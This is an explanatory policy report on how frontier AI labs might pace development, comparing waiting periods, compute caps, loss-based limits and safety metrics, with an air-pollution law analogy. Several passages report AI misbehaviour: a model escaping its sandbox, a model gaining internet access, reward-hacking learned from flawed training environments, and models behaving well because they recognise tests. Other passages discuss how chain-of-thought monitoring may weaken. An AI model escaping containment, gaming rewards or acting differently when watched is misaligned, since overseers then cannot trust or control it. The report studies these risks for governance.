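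### A schedule that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the main example of a schedule of safety goals. Anthropic chooses and publishes the goals and grades its own progress. The goals are not hard commitments, so missing one may embarrass the company but does not oblige it to delay a model.

Anthropic has met its goals for security projects and for finding jailbreaks, but how much progress this shows depends on how each goal was worded. Anyone with access to the company could confirm that the security projects exist, but starting them does not by itself make a model harder to steal. The goal for finding jailbreaks was more demanding because it required a result. The automated system's record against human competitors is much better evidence of progress, though Anthropic judged the result itself and the comparisons covered only one set of filters.

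A company that grades itself can also avoid reporting a missed goal by changing a difficult one before its deadline. Readers can detect this only if they can compare the original wording and date with the new ones. A schedule would be stronger if missing a deadline had a consequence. For example, Anthropic could promise not to begin its next training run until it had finished its central records of AI development.

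### OpenAI's pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI has slowed down mostly in response to events. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two such events, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

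A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

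These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop its most advanced work and start again. They also led to specific repairs, which a waiting period alone doesn't guarantee. But a company that slows down after incidents relies on the first serious one being noticed and survivable. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining without an incident avoids this problem, but the test for when to resume is less obvious.

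On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This requirement would apply during training as well as before release, so it could catch a model that misbehaves in the laboratory. OpenAI hoped the documentation would eventually amount to a full safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI required one review before staff could start using a research model and another before release.

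OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to do so and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

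*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that going beyond successive capability thresholds should require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. Downes, who writes about technology and education, thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

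He has a point about the evolving limits, which will restrain a developer only if something other than its own progress decides when they move. The requirement for safeguards is more substantial because the developer would have to show that it was ready before continuing. But it is still a proposal for shared standards, and OpenAI could endorse it without holding back any particular model.

### How much time a wait would buy

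The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control. If nothing useful happens during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic and suspects that six generations may be far too many.

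The calculation also overstates the delay to research, because the company keeps working during the wait with its previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Suppose research would be *m* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. The work done in a wait of *W* days would then have taken *W* / *m* days with the new model, so the wait delays research by *W* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

| Speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait |
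|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11.2 days | 48 days |

If each of Häggström's six generations doubled the speed of research, the total would be 42 days instead of 84. The formula leaves out how delays compound when each model helps to build the next, so a serious estimate needs to model the whole process.

Two such estimates appeared within days of the essay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

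| Restraint | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation. Lifland generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities.

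Even so, all the estimates are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week pretraining delay would do even less, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If these numbers are roughly right, the 14-day wait is mainly valuable as practice, because a company that has already separated its newest model from its capability research could lengthen the wait much more quickly in an emergency.

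### Whether a careful company should stop alone

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but will not commit Anthropic to waiting unless its competitors also wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He believes AI can be safe if companies build it carefully, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also considers six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

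A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then appears to reduce the chance of a good outcome. But the commenter's figures leave out the chance that a dramatic stop would persuade others to slow down. If a general slowdown had a 95% chance of going well, stopping alone would match the 80% chance from continuing if it had a 57% chance of causing such a slowdown. If the chance from continuing were 65% instead, a 14% chance of persuading the others would be enough.

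The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on how much safer a careful company is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the advantage is large. He reads Amodei as believing that excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers could make things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't think Amodei has shown that the same approach will work for superintelligence. He also argues that Anthropic's effort to set an example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

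Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He answers that rivals copy good practices, especially when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of one. That may well spread known practices, but it would not help much if safety requires a scientific discovery that no company has made.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the US needs an international agreement, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. If no agreement could be reached, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing to China. His dispute with Amodei is therefore mostly about how far away a solution to alignment is. A 90-day wait could be very useful if only three more months of testing are needed, but it would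 be almost useless if the problem needs ten years of research.

### Limits on models or limits on research

Making capability growth wait until safety work is complete seems to address the complaint that waiting periods are too short, but it depends on judging correctly when the work is complete. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails. He thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that auditors under strong pressure to let development continue would approve dangerous models on the basis of confusing arguments.

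Westover would object even if auditors could always identify a dangerous deployment. Thieves could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before anyone deployed it. A company might also stop too late if it first tested its ability to slow down when danger was already close. And a promise to stop at some future point does little to convince other countries, while a slowdown that set the company back today would show that it was serious. He admits that a gate might hold careful developers back for so long that an adversary overtakes them.

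In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objects to limits on models more generally. While a company is barred from training a stronger model, its researchers can keep finding better algorithms. If the pause lasted a year and algorithms improved at the rate in Anthropic's 2024 policy, the first training run afterwards could have 2.8 times the effective compute on the same hardware, or nearly eight times after a two-year pause. That jump would undo some of the delay, and safety researchers would face a much larger change than usual. Stein-Perlman expects the pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole the algorithms in the meantime.

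Westover therefore prefers to limit the research itself. His first choice is a compute cap, which limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. His second is a deployment lag, a waiting period before a company uses its new models in AI research. He suggests a lag of six months, at least twice as long as Amodei's.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how a cap on computing power for capability research could work. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. It then cuts capability research to 19% and raises the customer share to 51%, which leaves more for safety research and safeguards. The company's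 research would slow, but it could earn more from customers, so it might accept a cap more readily than a halt.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by a year. This delay is within the range Amodei wanted and far longer than any estimate for his waiting period. They are not very confident in the details and do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

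Jobs are hard to sort because work that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job with both effects as capability research, which closes a loophole but would discourage some useful safety work. A cap set as a share of computing power also loosens as a company grows. If the company quadrupled its total, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it used for capability research before the cap. Westover's version, which could limit this research to 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, would not grow with the company.

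Caps and lags avoid difficult judgements about safety because neither includes a safety requirement. A company could therefore obey either for years without learning how to control its models. Governments could fix this by turning a cap into a gate, raising the permitted speed of research only when developers met a safety milestone. Someone would then have to judge whether developers had met it, and Westover doubts that anyone can yet do this well.

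## Measuring whether safety has kept pace with capability

A rule that ties capability growth to safety progress requires measuring both. In the invented examples so far, capability and safeguards each had a numerical scale, so it was easy to see that both had grown by 50%. Real developers have several competing measures of capability and no agreed measure of safety. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how to measure capability, and each published data that companies normally keep secret.

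### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, a developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so some people call loss "log-perplexity".

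The table shows the calculation for two invented models and a text of four tokens.

| Token that came next | Older model's probability | Newer model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 25% | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 90% |
| Fourth | 10% | 30% |
| Loss | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can achieve this on ordinary text because what people write is partly unpredictable.

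*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions that each have two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a 60% chance on nine questions and a 1% chance on the tenth, so it gets nine right and has a loss of 0.92. The other gives the right answer a 49% chance on every question, so it gets all ten wrong, yet its loss is 0.71. This is an extreme case, and developers still find loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

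### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. If so, a single number could give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Unlike a benchmark, perplexity has no maximum score for models to reach, and a developer can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins.

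Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, although he expected them to help competitors see where the company stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732.

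He expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. For these reasons he proposed the common limit described earlier, which would combine perplexity with other measurements. Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing it, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He did not say exactly where the limit should be.

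OpenAI could reach the range within months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four at the faster rate. At the older rate, it would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

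The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. Loss would then fall steeply, but only briefly. gw does not claim this definitely happened, but thinks METR should have considered it.

Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the company may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

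Pachocki anticipated some of the criticism. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four problems he named:

- Loss figures are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure does not correspond to any particular danger that evaluators could test for.
- Loss does not reflect advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

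The last problem matters because progress may look slower near the minimum, where a fall of 0.01 could represent a much larger gain in ability than the same fall did in 2023.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

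His first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
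| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

This objection does not depend on Anthropic's choice of index. The public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* rank the four OpenAI models in the same order, with GPT-4.5 at about 137 and o3 at about 147. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3, so a regulator watching only loss would have missed the acceleration. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws built around pretraining could become outdated as companies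 turned to reasoning.

In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before but scores on Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index did not speed up to match. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the explanation, developers cannot yet reliably convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability.

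Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse without making its final model much weaker. It could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, switch to a method that does not predict the next token, or let the test data drift away from the format the model is used to. Some of these changes may be reasonable engineering choices, so a developer could make them without intending to cheat. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the company almost no commercial harm. It could lower its score on an index of finished models only by weakening its product or misreporting the results.

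Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that do occur. A milder version would be harder to notice. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.02. That would be enough to move a model from 0.69 to 0.71, out of the range that worries Pachocki.

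Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to reveal hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch flagrant cases, but that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. Manheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a particular dataset.

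Kaplan's third objection is the most serious because it suggests that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they might apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. An environment that accidentally rewards cheating can teach a model to seek high scores by any means, and more intensive training strengthens that tendency.

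Kaplan published misalignment scores for four Claude models as evidence that stronger pretraining can reduce misalignment. The models went through later training at the same time, and lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He suggests that models with stronger pretraining generalise better from alignment training.

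This evidence is preliminary, as he admits. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Four models from one company are too few to settle the question, and none of them shows what would happen if a company gave a small model far more reinforcement learning than usual.

Kaplan also acknowledges that better pretraining carries a risk. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. He answers that better pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. On balance, he thinks it would be riskier to limit pretraining and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted.

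Larsen and colleagues see the omission of later training as a gap in the proposal, because they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They would still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforced it, because developers could add other limits later. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, however, a limit on pretraining alone could do harm before the other limits were ready. Pachocki did propose using "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so he and Kaplan may disagree less than their exchange suggests.

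Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track:

- the overall capability of a finished model, using an index such as Epoch AI's;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

He wants embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, to test the strongest unreleased models. The waiting period after training would give them time for this testing.

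An index of finished models would correct the mistake of blocking GPT-4.5 before o3, but its scores would depend on how evaluators run the tests. Anthropic's chart, for example, compares Claude models in their best internal configuration with OpenAI models in publicly available configurations. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

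### Why the companies' loss figures are not comparable

Fable 5.2 has a pretraining loss of 0.237 and Astra has a loss of 0.761, but these values are not directly comparable. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two loss curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. The first company divides the passage into 120 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 1.00. The second divides it into 160 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 0.75. If the limit were 0.80 per token, only the second company's model would have crossed it.

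Manheim made this criticism on the day Pachocki published his proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. Manheim was not satisfied, because he thought a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why it needed adjusting to be fair.

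The OpenAI employees are right that the adjustment is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of words, or preferably characters, gives both companies in the example the same result. Manheim's complaint is about how OpenAI introduced the idea.

Differences in test data are harder to correct. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own private codebase, and code can be much more predictable than prose. A model could also do well on that code because it had learned OpenAI's programming habits. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one dataset for every company. The third party would have to keep the dataset secret, since a model trained on the text would score far too well. It would also need access to unreleased models. Otherwise, companies could report only the models they chose.

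Measurements need to be comparable between companies if they all face a common limit, but this matters much less if a rule judges each company on its own progress. Under such a rule, a company could use its own dataset and tokens, as long as it either kept them fixed or recalculated its old figures whenever it changed them.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure how quickly one company's models are improving. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

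Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

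In the main calculation, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

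METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

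Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew how much evidence was missing but could not check the most important parts for themselves. Even researchers who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

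Access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, while the public version gave the estimate only as less than two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible but made the result sound further from the threshold than it was.

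Two pseudonymous commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site, offer other explanations for the same trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-time change a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay finds that the data also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

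If AI is causing the acceleration, the rate may keep rising, because each better model could speed up the next, but if Anthropic has only adopted a better training method, the rate may stay at its new level. A rule about pace would treat the two cases alike until the trend had continued for longer. The estimates also vary so widely that, if a rule required safety work to speed up as much as capability, the required increase could be anywhere from 10% to 190%.

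### Possible measures of safety

Safety is harder to measure than capability because it has no equivalent of loss or a capability index. A useful measure should capture results, such as fewer successful attacks, and not just a company's effort, and it should keep the same meaning as models become stronger. None of the main candidates does both well.

| Measure | Effort or result? | Comparable as models grow stronger? |
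|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Result | Only if evaluators test old and new models against the same current attacks |
| Rate of cheating on tasks | Result | Partly, because stronger models may recognise tests or cheat less visibly |
| How far people can monitor written reasoning | Result | Poorly, because stronger models may not need to write their reasoning out |
| Security level | A result in principle, often effort in practice | Partly, because each level becomes harder to maintain as attackers improve |
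| Money, staff or computing power | Effort | The amounts are comparable, but what they achieve is not |

Resistance to jailbreaks is the most direct measure of protection against misuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, described earlier, the share of disallowed cyber requests that got through fell from 41% with Astra's predecessor to 8.5% with Astra, nearly a fivefold improvement. But a successful jailbreak of Astra gives an attacker a more capable assistant. If that assistant could do five times as much damage, the expected damage would be slightly higher than before, despite the improvement in refusals.

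Attackers also invent new jailbreaks, so last year's test may overstate a model's safety, while scores on a new test can't be compared with last year's. Evaluators can solve this by running the old model against the new attacks as well. The results show whether the new model resists today's attackers better than the old one does, which is the comparison a trajectory-based standard requires.

Cheating rates measure how often a model breaks the rules of a task to get a better result. If one organisation runs the same tests on every company's models, the results are easier to compare than the companies' loss figures.

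Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 cases of cheating a day if a company ran a million similar tasks daily. The rate also includes only the cheating that evaluators detect. A stronger model might behave well because it recognised the scenario, or cheat in a way the evaluators had not considered. A fall from 50% to 5% is therefore better evidence of progress than a fall from 1% to 0.5%, which could easily result from a change in what evaluators can detect.

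A model's written reasoning tends to become harder to monitor as its capability grows. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning somewhat harder to read, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. A developer could track this by planting known misbehaviour and recording what share of it a monitor catches. If that share fell from 95% to 80%, the share it missed would quadruple, from 5% to 20%.

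Monitoring is therefore a good early warning for a trajectory-based standard, since a developer's score would probably decline if it did nothing. But the measure applies only while models write out the reasoning that matters. If developers replaced this monitoring with the successor Pachocki hopes for, they would need a new measure and a way to connect it to the old one. A broader measure might last longer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people and systems oversee the actions of AI agents, along with how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power.

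RAND's scale defines security levels by a result, namely which attackers a developer can keep from stealing its models. Nobody can safely test this against a real hostile state, so assessors mostly check whether the developer has installed certain protections, which is closer to measuring effort. Simulated attacks by hired experts can provide some evidence of results.

The scale does not depend on what a model can do, which makes it more stable than the other result measures. But attackers also gain access to better AI, so a company that changes nothing may drop to a lower level. The steps between levels are also unequal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 may be far easier than moving from level 4 to level 5, which RAND considered impossible to reach when it wrote the scale. A company could also protect its models perfectly against theft without learning whether they were aligned.

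Money, staff and computing power are the easiest to count. Larsen and Dean think auditors could measure, to within about 6%, how a company divides its computing power, even if the company tried to deceive them. No measure of results is nearly that precise. But the auditors' figure would show only how much computing power the company had used for safety research, and researchers can work for years on an approach that fails.

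Effort also becomes harder to interpret as AI does more of the research. Suppose a company has 100 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. If AI triples what the capability researchers can do but only doubles what the safety researchers can do, the capability group will get 50% more done even though the groups are the same size. This could easily happen, because AI learns best from tasks with clear answers, and it is often unclear whether a safety method has worked.

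### Comparing the two rates

Even with good measures of capability and safety, a developer would still need a way to compare them. For example, in Anthropic's figures, the AECI score rose from 177.4 to 179.4 between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, an increase of 1.1%, while the misalignment score fell from 2.79 to 2.67, an improvement of 4.3%. Measured by percentage change, safety improved almost four times as much as capability.

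But the zero point of the capability scale is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius. Epoch AI fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Subtracting 150 points from every AECI score would not change the ranking of models or the gaps between them. The two Claude models would then score 27.4 and 29.4, and the same gain would be 7.3%. Capability would now appear to have improved faster than safety, although neither model had changed.

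The result of a ratio rule written in percentages would therefore depend on where zero was set on each scale. The rule could instead state how much safety improvement it required for each extra point of capability, but someone would have to choose that amount. One principled way to choose it would be to estimate how much each change affected the likelihood and severity of harm, but the need for that same estimate is what makes fixed risk thresholds so hard to apply.

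A simpler rule would avoid the exchange rate by requiring that no important safety measure get worse when capability improves. This is much weaker than requiring safety to keep pace with capability, and applying it would still take judgement. For instance, Fable 5.2 would pass on its misalignment score, but it was also the most aware of being evaluated, which makes that score harder to trust. Pachocki's milestone also avoids the exchange rate, because developers would only have to reach it once before moving on. But they would first have to agree on what a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring must detect, how reliably, and in how capable a model.

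## Fixed limits and moving standards in environmental law

Environmental regulators have also had to write rules without a reliable measure of safety. For twenty years, US law on toxic air pollution relied on a fixed standard of acceptable risk. Congress then switched to a moving standard, a limit that regulators derive from what the cleanest plants achieve and can tighten as those plants improve. This is closer to holding every AI developer to the level of its safest competitor than to a trajectory-based standard, which would tie each plant's growth to its own progress.

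### Seven pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants, substances such as mercury and benzene that can cause cancer, birth defects or other serious illness. From 1970 it required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list each pollutant and limit its emissions to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect public health", a risk threshold with no numerical value.

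EPA had listed eight pollutants by 1990 and finished standards for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). At that rate, it would have needed 540 years to set standards for the 189 substances that Congress listed in 1990. US industry was releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

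The wording of the rule was part of the problem. EPA had to assess the risk from each pollutant, but for many substances that cause cancer it could not identify any concentration that was completely safe. Requiring an ample margin of safety for these substances could therefore mean zero emissions, which would close whole industries. The law did not define an acceptable level of risk, and companies and campaigners fought over many of the standards in court.

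EPA also bore the burden of proof. A plant could keep emitting a pollutant until EPA had listed it and set a limit, so scientific doubts prolonged the delay. Anthropic's 2024 policy instead put the burden on the company, which avoided this delay but created the difficulties described earlier.

### Limits based on the cleanest 12%

In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the law and told EPA to regulate them by type of plant instead of one substance at a time. It required standards for at least 40 types of plant within two years and for all types within ten.

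The strictest rules apply to "major sources", which emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Section 112 sets a minimum strictness for these rules. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants.

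Suppose an industry has 50 plants of equal size. The best 12% are the six cleanest plants, which emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 tonnes of a toxic metal a year, an average of 4.

| Plants | Tonnes a year before | Tonnes a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanest | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 3 |
| Third and fourth | 4 each | 4 each |
| Fifth | 5 | 4 |
| Sixth | 6 | 4 |
| Other 44 | 15 each on average | 4 each |
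| All 50 | 684 | 197 |

The limit is the average of the six cleanest plants, so even two of those six have to improve. Total emissions fall by 71%. A new plant could emit no more than 2 tonnes. EPA may set stricter limits after considering cost, but not weaker ones. EPA explains that companies can choose the cheapest way to comply.

To make this calculation, EPA needs only emissions data and a way to rank the plants. It doesn't need to know how dangerous 4 tonnes of the metal is. The calculation is much easier than proving a level safe, and EPA has since set standards for more than 100 types of source. It estimates that national emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and 2014, although cleaner vehicles and fuels also contributed. Some lawyers had expected a worse result, including Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), who thought the new programme might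 prove no more effective than the old one.

The law also protects companies that try out better equipment. A plant that has only recently reached the strictest rate achievable at the time does not count towards the average. If this rule excluded the cleanest plant in the example, and the plant that replaced it in the average emitted 8 tonnes, the limit would rise from 4 to 5. This weakens the standard slightly, but the company's improvement at one plant does not immediately tighten the limit for all its others.

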